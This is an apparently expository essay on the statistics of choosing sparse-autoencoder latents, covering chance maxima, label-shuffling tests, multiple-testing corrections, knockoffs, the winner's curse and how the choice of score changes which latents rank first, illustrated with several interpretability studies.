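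When there is no real difference between two groups of $n$ texts, Cohen's $d$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The reasoning study used 1,000 texts per group, which gives a standard error of 0.045, so the highest score expected by chance in a dictionary of 16,384 latents is about 0.2. The top sets in the study's main configurations averaged 0.68 to 1.04, and its filters excluded anything below 0.3, so luck in the choice of texts cannot explain these scores.

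Chance produces much higher top scores in smaller samples. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the latents behind a model's misaligned answers using 35 pairs of completions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference in attribution, from a dictionary that typically has 2 million. Suppose one divided each latent's average difference by the standard deviation of its 35 differences. The standard error of this score would be $1/\sqrt{35} \approx 0.17$, and the best of 2 million unrelated latents would score about 0.85 to 0.9, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

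The table gives the chance maximum for these cases and a few others. The lower figure in each range is the expected maximum for independent normal scores, and the upper figure comes from the rule.

| Latents | Texts | Standard error | Chance maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1,000 per side | 0.045 | 0.18–0.20 |
| 16,384 | 100 per side | 0.141 | 0.56–0.62 |
| 2 million | 1,000 per side | 0.045 | 0.22–0.24 |
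| 2 million | 148 pairs | 0.082 | 0.41–0.44 |
| 2 million | 35 pairs | 0.169 | 0.85–0.91 |

Dictionary size affects the chance maximum much less than the number of texts does. Going from 16,384 latents to 2 million raises the chance maximum by about a quarter, while cutting the texts from 1,000 to 100 more than triples it. A researcher with a very large dictionary can therefore compensate with a moderate amount of extra text. About 115 pairs are enough to bring the chance maximum for 2 million latents down to 0.5.

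This does not show that the top latents in the OpenAI study ranked highly by chance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked latents by unstandardised attribution, so the figure of 0.9 does not apply directly, and they tested each latent separately by steering. Their plots of steering effects include a grey band showing the typical range for random latents. The band helps judge whether a single latent's effect could be due to chance, but it is too narrow for judging the best of 100. If it covered 95 percent of random latents, about five of any 100 unrelated latents would fall outside it.

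### Correlated latents and uneven noise

The rule assumes that the scores are normal and equally noisy, and how close it comes to the true maximum depends on the latents being independent. Real latents often fire together, which makes the rule too strict. It remains a valid upper limit because the expected number of high scores is a sum over latents, correlated or not. If 16,384 latents varied like 1,000 independent ones, the expected maximum would drop from about 4.0 standard errors to 3.2.

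Heavy tails have the opposite effect, and its size depends on the score. Suppose a latent fires on just one of 2,000 texts, with an enormous activation. It could rank first by raw difference in means purely because of the side on which that text happened to fall. Cohen's $d$ is much less sensitive to such an outlier, because the text raises the standard deviation along with the mean. However large the activation, $d$ is 0.045, exactly one standard error.

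This protection weakens in small samples, where the standard deviation is a rough estimate. With 35 pairs of normally distributed differences, the score follows a $t$ distribution with 34 degrees of freedom. Its heavier tails raise the highest score expected by chance among 2 million latents from about 0.85 to just over 1.

Long tails are common in practice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a small fraction of the latents account for most of the total shift. The shape of the histogram doesn't show whether such a tail comes from a few latents with real links or from a few that vary a lot on any text.

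### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by measuring the chance maximum directly on their own data. Neuroscientists have long done this with brain scans, where they compute a statistic for every voxel (a small cube of brain volume) and want to know whether the highest means anything. *Speeding up Permutation Testing in Neuroimaging* (2015) explains that the maximum usually has no formula because neighbouring voxels are so strongly correlated, and that a permutation test needs no assumption about the distribution. *Accelerating Permutation Testing in Voxel-wise Analysis through Subspace Tracking* (2017) sets out the procedure, which carries over to latents:

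1. Score every latent with the true labels and note the highest score.
2. Pool the texts and deal them at random into groups of the original sizes. Each text keeps all its latent activations.
3. Score every latent again with these false labels, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The recorded maxima form the null distribution.
5. Count how many of them reach the true maximum. If $b$ of $P$ shuffles do, then $p = (b+1)/(P+1)$.

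Because each text moves as a unit, the shuffled data keep both the extreme activations and the correlations between latents. Step 3 accounts for the size of the dictionary, since each recorded value is the best of all $m$ latents. The procedure also takes little compute for SAEs, because the researcher computes the activations once and each shuffle only requires new averages.

### A test on introspective answers

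Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran such a test while studying how small chat models talk about themselves. They gave Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones about recipes and car repairs, and sampled 100 completions per prompt. They sorted the completions into three pools. Pool A contained the 1,633 introspective answers with at least one of eight words such as "consciousness" and "reality", pool B the 367 with none of them, and pool C 1,994 practical answers.

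For each of about 32,000 latents they averaged the activation over each completion and then over each pool, giving $\bar a_A$, $\bar a_B$ and $\bar a_C$. Their ranking score is the average of two standardised contrasts:

$$s_i = \frac{z_i^{AB} + z_i^{AC}}{2}$$

Here $z_i^{AB}$ is latent $i$'s difference between pools A and B, standardized by subtracting the mean difference across all latents and dividing by the standard deviation of those differences, and $z_i^{AC}$ is the same for pools A and C. They kept the top 50 latents.

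To build the null distribution, they randomly assigned the completions to pools of the same sizes 200 times, recording the largest raw difference $\bar a_A - \bar a_C$ each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 3.34. The true labels gave 31.55, 22 times the average and far above the maximum from any shuffle. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/201, just under 0.005, so more shuffles would have given a smaller value.

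The shuffle test used the raw difference because the ranking score, a $z$-score, would have been misleading. A $z$-score measures how far a latent stands from the other latents, so if every difference in the dictionary shrank by the same factor, the standard deviation would shrink too and no $z$-score would change. Shuffling the labels has a very similar effect. Suppose the true labels give a largest difference of 30 and a standard deviation across latents of 0.5, so the top $z$ is 60. Shuffled labels might give a largest difference of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.02, for a top $z$ of 70. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that shuffled labels did produce the higher top $z$ in their data. Cohen's $d$ avoids this problem because it divides by the variation of one latent across texts, which shuffling leaves nearly unchanged.

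The latent with the raw difference of 31.55 ranked only 15th, while the top-ranked latent, which the researchers labelled "philosophy-of-mind", had a raw difference of 11.87. The raw difference compares pools A and C, but the ranking also counts the contrast between A and B, where the 15th-ranked latent must do worse than the philosophy latent. The 15th-ranked latent may respond to introspective answers in general, with or without the eight words.

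Strictly, then, the $p$-value applies to the latent ranked 15th. It doesn't directly cover the ranking, because half of the ranking rests on the contrast $\bar a_A - \bar a_B$, which the shuffles did not test. That contrast is also noisier because pool B has only 367 completions. For a latent that varies equally in all pools, the standard error of this contrast is about 1.7 times that of $\bar a_A - \bar a_C$.

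The same 200 maxima can still be used to test other latents on A against C. A latent passes at the 5 percent level if no more than nine of the 200 maxima reach its raw difference. This controls the risk of even one false positive, because the highest score among all latents is always at least as high as the highest among the unrelated ones. The philosophy latent passes easily, since its difference of 11.87 is far above 3.34. At least 21 others in the top 50 also pass, because the paper reports 22 latents there with a mean activation of at least 5 in pool A and below 1 in pool C, which puts each difference above 4.

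However, a threshold on raw differences favours latents with large activations. The null maxima come from the latents that vary most, so a latent with small activations and a small but very consistent difference would fail the test. Repeating the test with $d$ would treat latents with large and small activations more equally. Researchers who can accept a few false positives may prefer to limit the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does.

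### Completions that share a prompt

Shuffling single completions assumes they are interchangeable, but the Qwen data contain 100 answers to each of 40 prompts, and answers to the same prompt resemble each other. For example, a latent might fire only on tomato soup recipes, with an average activation of 60 on those recipes. Shuffling single completions would spread the recipes almost evenly over the two pools, so the difference in means would stay around 0.3. Splitting the prompts at random into two groups of 20 would put all the recipes in one pool and give a difference of 3. For this latent, the shuffle underestimates the difference that chance could produce by a factor of about ten.

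In general, with $c$ completions per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between completions that share one, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

If the null maxima grow in proportion, then with $c = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$ the upper end of the null range rises by a factor of 3.3, from 3.34 to about 11. The philosophy latent, at 11.87, would barely exceed that, and latents with differences of 4 or 5 would fall short. With $\rho = 0.5$, the upper end would be about 24, still below the largest difference. The finding that some latent separates these pools is therefore fairly well supported, but the evidence for lower-ranked latents is much weaker than it appears from the 200 shuffles.

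Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recognise the problem elsewhere in the paper. They resample whole prompts for some of their behavioural results, which widens the interval for one unsteered rate from 13 percentage points to 20. With 12 answers per prompt, that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.1. This estimate comes from the model's written answers, so the correlation for any particular latent could be quite different.

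Researchers could fix this by shuffling whichever units are independent. For A against C, they could reassign whole prompts, keeping each prompt's completions together. There are about 138 billion ways to split 40 prompts into two groups of 20, which is more than enough for this test. For A against B, they could shuffle labels within each prompt, since both kinds of answer can come from the same prompt. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies latents in a protein-structure model, similarly resamples whole proteins for some of its intervals because the building blocks within one protein are not independent.

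### How stable the ranks are

Even if a latent scores above chance, its exact rank may be due to luck. To measure this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a bootstrap. In each of 500 rounds, they randomly resampled the completions in each pool with replacement, keeping the pool's original size, and recomputed the ranking. All 12 of their headline latents were in the top 50 in every round.

Noise would not produce this result. If a dictionary had about 32,000 equally noisy, independent latents with no real links, the top latent would return to the top 50 in only about half the resamples, and the twelfth in about a fifth.

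The latents' exact ranks were less certain. The 95 percent interval for the philosophy latent was rank 1 to 2, but it was 8 to 17 for a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" and 3 to 22 for one labelled "wonder/cosmos". A study that kept only the top ten could easily have missed either one. The intervals are also probably too narrow. The paper mentions "cluster resampling", but its appendices describe drawing completions within pools, so the bootstrap, like the shuffle, does not account for shared prompts.

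The LessWrong post checks stability differently. In reply to a comment, the author fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds and compared the top 200 latents. In Llama, 145 latents appeared in all three lists, including all ten that the post presents as relevant to misalignment. In Qwen, 158 did. Three random draws of 200 latents from 131,072 would almost never share even one.

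This rules out luck in the fine-tuning, but with so many latents in the dictionary, some could still score high by chance. The post ranks latents by the cosine similarity between their direction and the average change in activations. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of 1/64, so the best of 131,072 random directions would reach about 0.07. The ten Llama latents have similarities of 0.079 to 0.134, so the lowest barely exceed what chance would produce. If the three runs changed the model in nearly the same direction, a chance match with that direction would reappear in all three. The evidence for the lowest of the ten therefore comes almost entirely from what they respond to and what happens when the model is steered with them.

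### What beating chance leaves open

A shuffle test can only reject the hypothesis that the labels make no difference. In the Qwen study, that hypothesis is that no latent responds differently to musings about consciousness and instructions for changing a tyre, which few people would have believed beforehand. Rejecting it does not show whether a latent tracks introspection, abstract vocabulary, the first person or the absence of numbered steps. The researchers also chose pool A by its vocabulary, so a latent that only detects one of the eight words would have a good chance of scoring high. More completions would lower the maximum score expected by chance, but would not distinguish between these explanations.

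The reasoning latents show that the two questions can have different answers. Every latent in Ma and colleagues' top sets had passed a significance test before they inserted any tokens. The test used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each $p$-value by the number of tests. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, passing requires an uncorrected $p$ below about 0.0000006. The differences between reasoning text and web text were real, but most of the latents still responded to a few inserted words.

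In the LessWrong post, the ten Llama latents became more active after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but they also did so, to a lesser extent, in a second model fine-tuned on good medical advice. The author found this surprising and suggested, with very low confidence, that any fine-tuning might bring out latents that the original chat model suppresses. The three seeds could not have revealed this possible confound, because every run used the bad advice.

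## How far down the list the statistical evidence reaches

A fixed cut, such as the top 100, keeps the same number of latents however strong or weak the evidence is. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) used one SAE to reanalyse written answers from published economics experiments, testing every active latent for a difference between treated and untreated participants. At the same error limit, 162 latents passed in an experiment on explanations of inflation, 17 in a related experiment with news articles, 15 in one on political dissent, and 128 in one that compared emails written with and without access to ChatGPT. A top-100 rule would have dropped 62 latents that passed in the first experiment and added 83 that did not in the second.

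Some correction is necessary because uncorrected tests produce too many false positives. In Carlson's example, a treatment affects 100 of 10,000 latents. Testing each latent at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected ones. Even if the tests also found all 100 affected latents, about 83 percent of the flagged latents would be false positives.

### Two corrections on one list of p-values

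A latent's $p$-value is the probability that a latent with no link to the property would score at least as high. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error by the number of tests $m$ and uses the result as the limit for every $p$-value. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with a limit of $iq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share of false positives. The table applies both methods to ten latents at 5 percent.

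| Rank | $p$-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni keeps two latents. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps every latent down to the last rank at which the $p$-value is within its limit, here the fifth. That includes the fourth latent, even though its $p$-value of 0.022 is above its own limit of 0.020. The reasoning is that if none of the ten latents had a link, about $10 \times 0.025 = 0.25$ of them would have $p$-values below 0.025 by chance. Five do, so the estimated share of false positives among them is $0.25/5$, or 5 percent.

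Bonferroni limits the probability of at least one false positive to 5 percent, however the latents are correlated. If the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way, Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents, to 5 percent.

The gap between the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg cutoffs grows with the size of the dictionary. With 16,384 latents and 1,000 texts per group, a latent needs a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.20 to pass Bonferroni. If 1,000 latents pass Benjamini-Hochberg, the last of them needs only about 0.12. The top sets of latents in Ma and colleagues' study scored far above both cutoffs, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of text probably extended well past rank 100.

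### Expected and actual errors

An expected false positive share of 5 percent is an average over many repetitions of a study, and the share in a single study can be much higher. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, warn that correlated tests make the actual share highly variable. The procedure may select nothing in most repetitions but return many more false positives than the target suggests when it does select something. A variant of Benjamini-Hochberg controls the expected share under any dependence between tests, but it divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 10.3 for $m = 16{,}384$ latents.

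Carlson instead limits the number of false positives. The method resembles the shuffle test on maximum scores, but it sets the threshold by the fifth-largest chance score in each random resample. It then removes most of the latents that passed, recalculates the threshold, and repeats this until no more pass. In large samples, the probability of five or more false positives is at most 5 percent, so one can be fairly confident that at least 158 of the 162 latents it kept in the inflation experiment are real. Bonferroni kept 97 in that experiment, and a version of Carlson's method that allows no false positives kept 106. In the news experiment, Carlson's method kept 17 latents, and the two stricter methods kept three each.

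A limit on the number of errors can also limit their actual share of the list. If at most four of the 162 latents are false, a researcher could add the next 13. Even if all 13 were false, the list would have at most 17 errors in 175, just under 10 percent. The 17 latents from the news experiment are too few for the same claim, because four errors would already be 24 percent of the list.

These guarantees depend on large samples, and the email experiment had only 138 texts. Carlson suggests checking the guarantees by randomly assigning participants to made-up treatment groups, so any latent that passes must be a false positive.

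### Comparing each latent with a fake copy

All these methods can also select a latent only because it correlates with a more relevant one. Suppose one latent responds to praise in film reviews and another to exclamation marks, which often accompany praise. Both latents activate differently on positive and negative reviews, so the methods can select both, even though the exclamation marks may add no information about whether a review is positive once the praise is taken into account.

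Model-X knockoffs test for that added information. The method extends a procedure from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which applied only to linear models with at least as many observations as variables. Candès and colleagues call a variable "null" if the outcome is independent of it given all the other variables. For latents, the procedure works as follows:

1. Generate a fake copy of every latent's activations without looking at the labels. The copies must imitate the originals so well that swapping any set of latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
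2. Train one model to predict the label from the originals and copies together. Record the importance of each original, $Z_j$, and of its copy, $\tilde Z_j$, for example as the sizes of their regression coefficients.
3. Calculate $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$. A large positive value is evidence that the original contains information its copy lacks.
4. Choose the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies the inequality below, and select every latent with $W_j \geq t$.

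$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

The threshold works because a null latent and its copy are interchangeable, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many null latents lie at or above $t$. If 40 latents have $W \geq 0.2$ and three have $W \leq -0.2$, the estimated share of null latents among the 40 is $(1+3)/40$, or 10 percent.

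Because of the added 1 in the numerator, a 10 percent target yields either no latents or at least ten, and a 5 percent target yields either none or at least 20. This could explain a result in Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. Khera tested 89 latents in GPT-2 small by ablation, using a relative of Benjamini-Hochberg that is valid under any dependence, and found six that mattered for a task about who receives something in a sentence. Knockoffs found none on the same data. If Khera used the threshold above at the same 5 percent, knockoffs could not have returned only six latents. The two methods also test different things, since ablation tests whether the model relies on a latent and knockoffs test whether the latent helps predict a label.

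### The 129 sentiment latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to a dictionary of 32,768 SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated a knockoff copy of each, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. At a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, the threshold was $W = 0.158$ and 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and the rest do not.

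The guarantee can only apply to the 512 latents that entered the test, which are 1.6 percent of the dictionary. Choosing them by average activation doesn't bias the test, because it ignores the labels, but it favours latents that fire often. The results suggest that this excluded useful latents. The latent with the third-highest $W$ fired on only 5.2 percent of inputs, and its average activation was about a tenth that of the most active latent in the top ten. Other rare latents could be just as informative and have been excluded. A latent might also have been selected because it correlates with one of the 32,256 excluded latents, since the test only adjusts for the other 511.

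Even within the 512, the guarantee holds only if the copies meet the condition in step 1. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution that matched the latents' averages and correlations. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas Gaussian copies can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. Swapping a rarely active latent with such a copy would visibly change the data, which violates the condition. The paper's abstract mentions the Gaussian approximation, but its introduction claims a guarantee that doesn't assume normality.

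How much this matters for the 129 latents is unknown. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in modelling each variable given the others, so a slightly wrong model does little harm. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) gives conditions under which approximate copies, including Gaussian ones, still control the rate in large samples, though without the exact guarantee for finite samples. But *Knockoffs for the Mass* (2018) shows that the guarantee fails even in very simple settings if the model of the variables is too crude, and proposes more flexible models, such as mixtures of Gaussians. Researchers could measure the problem for SAEs by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few known latents, and counting how many other latents the procedure selects.

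Even if the copies are perfect, it does not follow that three-quarters of the latents are noise, because a latent can have an effect and still fail the test. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive $W$, so at most 180 had a negative one. Null latents should be negative about as often as positive, so there should be at most about 360 of them, and at least about 152 latents should carry information. If a tenth of the 129 listed latents are false discoveries, about 116 are real, so under the method's own assumptions some informative latents probably missed the threshold.

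Latents can also fail because they overlap. If two respond to praise in nearly the same way, each adds little to the other, and both may get a low $W$ despite tracking sentiment well. Overlap also makes the copies less useful, because Enkhbayar's construction uses one constant to control how far all the copies differ from their originals, and strong correlation between any of the latents forces this constant towards zero. Gimenez and colleagues point out that copies identical to the originals would satisfy every condition but lead to no discoveries.

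Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative $W$, from −0.297 to −0.445, as actively misleading. But a negative $W$ means only that the regression gave a larger coefficient to the copy, which contains no extra information about the label. Null latents should have negative values about half the time, and the method uses those values to estimate its errors. If the value of −0.445 came from a null latent, chance could equally have produced +0.445, which is higher than the average of 0.363 among the selected latents. A different random draw of copies might therefore change the list, but the study reports only one seed.

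### Selected scores are too high

Even when the cut is valid, the scores above it overstate the latents' true effects on average. This bias, known as the winner's curse, arises because an observed score is the true effect plus noise, and latents with favourable noise are more likely to be selected.

Stricter significance cutoffs lead to larger overestimates among the latents that pass. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, only about 1 percent of those with a true $d$ of 0.1, measured with a standard error of 0.045, would pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.20. Their observed $d$ would average about 0.22, more than twice the true value. About 31 percent would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff of 0.12, with an average of about 0.15. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) notes that severe corrections for multiple tests also lead to large overestimates in genomics.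 It shows that the usual confidence intervals for significant results contain the true effect too rarely when a study has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting it. For clinical trials, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a significant result from a study of median power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9.

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls every score towards zero according to how noisy it is. If true effects across the dictionary follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise has standard error $\sigma$, then the best estimate of a latent's true effect is

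$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times \text{observed score}$$

If $\tau = 0.1$ and each group has 1,000 texts, $\sigma$ is about 0.045 and the factor is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.002) \approx 0.83$, so an observed score of 0.40 becomes 0.33. With the same $\tau$ but only 35 pairs of texts, $\sigma$ is about 0.17 and the factor is $0.01/(0.01 + 0.029) \approx 0.26$, so the same score becomes 0.10.

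The difference is clearest at the top of the list, where the study with fewer texts would produce a higher score for a latent with a weaker estimated effect. Under these assumptions, the highest of 2 million scores from 35 pairs would be about 1.0, and the estimated true effect behind it about 0.25. With 1,000 texts per group and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the highest score would be about 0.44 and the estimated true effect 0.36.

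Researchers can estimate $\tau$ from their own data by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores and taking the square root. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.11 and the standard error is 0.045, then $\tau \approx \sqrt{0.0121 - 0.0020} \approx 0.1$. The assumption that true effects are normally distributed is harder to defend, because a few latents may have large effects while most have almost none. A single factor would then shrink the large effects too much and the small ones too little. The reasoning latents are probably such a case, since average scores of 0.68 to 1.04 would be nearly impossible if true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1.

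### Selecting on one half and estimating on the other

Splitting the data avoids any assumption about the distribution of true effects. Researchers rank and select latents on one half of the texts, then score those same latents again on the other half. The noise in the second half didn't influence the selection, so it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Selected latents with a true $d$ of 0.1 would average 0.1 on the new texts.

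Splitting 1,000 texts per group into two halves of 500 makes the estimates less precise. The standard error in each half rises from 0.045 to 0.063, which raises the Bonferroni cut from 0.20 to about 0.29. A latent with a true $d$ of 0.25 would have about an 86 percent chance of passing on the full data but only 29 percent on half. Splitting 35 pairs would lose too much precision, because with 17 pairs the best of 2 million unrelated latents would score at least 1.2.

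The sets of data used to select latents and to measure their effects need not be equal in size. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected latents on 7,063 prompts, using Benjamini-Hochberg within each task, and used another 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. Compared with using all the data for both steps, an 80/20 split like this one raises the standard error by only 12 percent for selection but more than doubles it for estimation. This is sensible when finding the latents is harder than measuring them. Carlson holds out 10 to 20 percent of the texts to test the descriptions that a language model writes for the selected latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also trains the SAE on separate text.

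The split only works if the two halves are independent, so all completions of one prompt have to go in the same half. Researchers also have to report every latent they selected. If they rank the latents again on the second half and report only the best, the winner's curse returns. Splitting also does not remove confounds, which are usually present in both halves.

Held-out texts can also reveal weak effects much further down the list than tests of single latents can. Researchers could rank the whole dictionary on the first half of the texts, divide the ranking into bands, and average the held-out scores in each band. A true $d$ of 0.03 is too small to detect in a single latent when the standard error is 0.063. If 100 such latents were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.006, which would put it nearly five standard errors above zero. Correlations between latents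 make the average less precise, but researchers could measure by how much by shuffling the held-out labels. The band averages would indicate roughly where in the ranking the difference between the two kinds of text disappears, but not which latents in a band are responsible for it.

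## How the choice of score changes which latents rank first

The latent with the largest activation difference may not have the largest effect on what a model writes. Researchers score latents to answer three questions, and a latent can rank first for one question and near the bottom for another.

| Question | Typical scores | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| What does the latent respond to? | Activation difference, Cohen's $d$, AUC, frequency ratio | Activations on two sets of text |
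| What did it contribute to an output? | Ablation effect, attribution | Measured or estimated change in the output without the latent |
| What could it make the model do? | Steering effect, output score, gradient | Measured or estimated change in the output with more of the latent |

Suppose the log-probability of an answer rises in proportion to each latent's activation, at a different rate for each latent. A latent's contribution is then its activation times its rate, while the effect of steering depends only on the rate.

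| Latent | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution | Effect of adding 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 |

Each latent ranks first on a different score. A is very active but barely affects the answer, and C would affect it strongly but is inactive in this text. A study that ranked latents by activation and kept only the top one would report A.

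Scores that measure the same thing, such as a latent's effect on the output, can disagree too. If a latent has an activation of 5 on every text, setting it to zero may change the output a great deal, but setting it to its average changes nothing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a few extremely large activations can also distort ablation rankings.

### Three scores that chose similar latents

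Ma and colleagues repeated their reasoning experiment with two other scores to check whether the results depended on Cohen's $d$. Under $d$, 90 percent of the top 100 latents were token-sensitive to some degree, compared with 95 percent under AUC and 96 percent under the frequency ratio. All nine latents that remained context-dependent under the new scores failed the counterexample test.

This is good evidence that the choice among these three scores did not produce the high token sensitivity at the top of this list, but weak evidence about other lists and lower ranks. Ma and colleagues ran the check only on layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B with s1K, one of the two most token-sensitive configurations in the study. A different score could have changed the result more at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, where 55 percent of the top latents were context-dependent.

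They also applied the same filters on $d$, AUC and significance whichever score they used, so a latent that did well only on the frequency ratio could not enter the list. The hypothetical rare reasoning latent from earlier would have a ratio of 6, against 2.9 for the common cue latent, but the AUC filter would remove it. Ma and colleagues classified only 78 latents for Gemma-2-9B on s1K, presumably because no others passed the filters. If so, any score would have returned the same 78.

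The three top sets overlap heavily, so the three percentages are not independent results. The AUC and frequency-ratio sets have the same mean $d$ (0.830) and the same mean AUC (0.667). Ranking by AUC selects the eligible latents with the highest AUCs, so another set can match that mean only if it contains mostly the same latents or others with nearly the same AUCs. The figures of 95 and 96 percent may therefore come from nearly the same set of latents.

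All three scores are also based on a latent's highest activation on any token in a text. Changing the texts affected which latents ranked first much more than changing the score did. In this configuration, the top sets for s1K and General Inquiry share only 16 latents.

### Activation scores that disagree

Activation-based scores can produce very different lists of latents when no common filter is applied first. In the master's thesis *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerlach (2026) looked for latents related to six emotions in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,072 latents. For each emotion, Gerlach kept the top 50 latents under each score. A language model then read the five tokens that each latent most promotes and selected the latents that fit the emotion. The table gives the number selected, averaged over the six emotions.

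| Score | Selected from the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Power score, best setting | 27.8 |
| Frequency difference | 25.0 |
| Harmonic mean of frequency and magnitude | 21.5 |
| Difference in means | 16.5 |
| Magnitude difference | 6.0 |
| Simple average of frequency and magnitude | 5.7 |
| All lists combined | 49.5 |

The power score, which Gerlach devised, multiplies the relative difference in means by a power of how often the latent fires on the target texts. The magnitude score compares how strongly a latent activates when it fires at all:

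$$s_i^{\mathrm{mag}} = \frac{c_i^{+} - c_i^{-}}{c_i^{-} + \epsilon}$$

Here $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on the target and comparison texts where it is active, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If a latent fires on one target text and no comparison text, $c_i^{-}$ is zero and the score becomes very large. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a single activation of 20 gives a score of 2,000.

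This probably explains most of the table. The magnitude list would fill up with latents that fired once or twice, and the simple average would have the same problem because the frequency difference cannot exceed 1. The harmonic mean avoids this because, when the magnitude $m$ is very large and the frequency difference is $f$, $2mf/(m+f)$ is close to $2f$, so the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by $f$.

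The exact counts are less reliable. Gerlach told the language model to choose a minimal set and reject latents with overlapping tokens, so it could drop a relevant latent because a similar one came earlier in the list. The same latent might then survive in another list, which would inflate the combined total. Gerlach also tried at least nine settings of the power score on the same six emotions, so that score's small lead over the frequency difference means little. The thesis also doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen latents. But these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 25 latents and six.

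Two reasonable definitions of change can also select different latents. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three language models on seven mixtures of facts, with the share of facts new to the model rising from 0 to 100 percent. Their method keeps latents whose average activation rises or falls steadily across the mixtures. A difference in means compares only models trained on known facts with models trained on unknown ones. When both methods kept the same number of latents, only 18 to 41 percent of the latents were the same. A latent that stayed flat through six mixtures and jumped at the seventh would have a large difference in means but fail the test for a steady trend.

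No activation score seems best for steering in general. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares four ways of choosing a set of latents to steer with. The table shows how often the steered models produced text with the intended sentiment. Without steering, both models succeeded about 38 percent of the time.

| Score used to choose latents | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
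|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the behaviour | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Difference in means | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Difference in firing frequency | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| High on both differences | 45.1% | 50.0% |

The scores rank in opposite orders on the two models. The exact reversal is partly luck, because some of the gaps on Gemma are within the variation between repeated runs. But mutual information leads by six percentage points on Llama and comes last on Gemma, so a researcher could not safely assume that the best score on one model is also the best on the other.

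### Estimating what a latent contributed

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to estimate how much each latent had contributed to a bad answer the model had given. They chose it because first filtering latents by activation difference, as the earlier OpenAI study did, can discard the ones that matter most.

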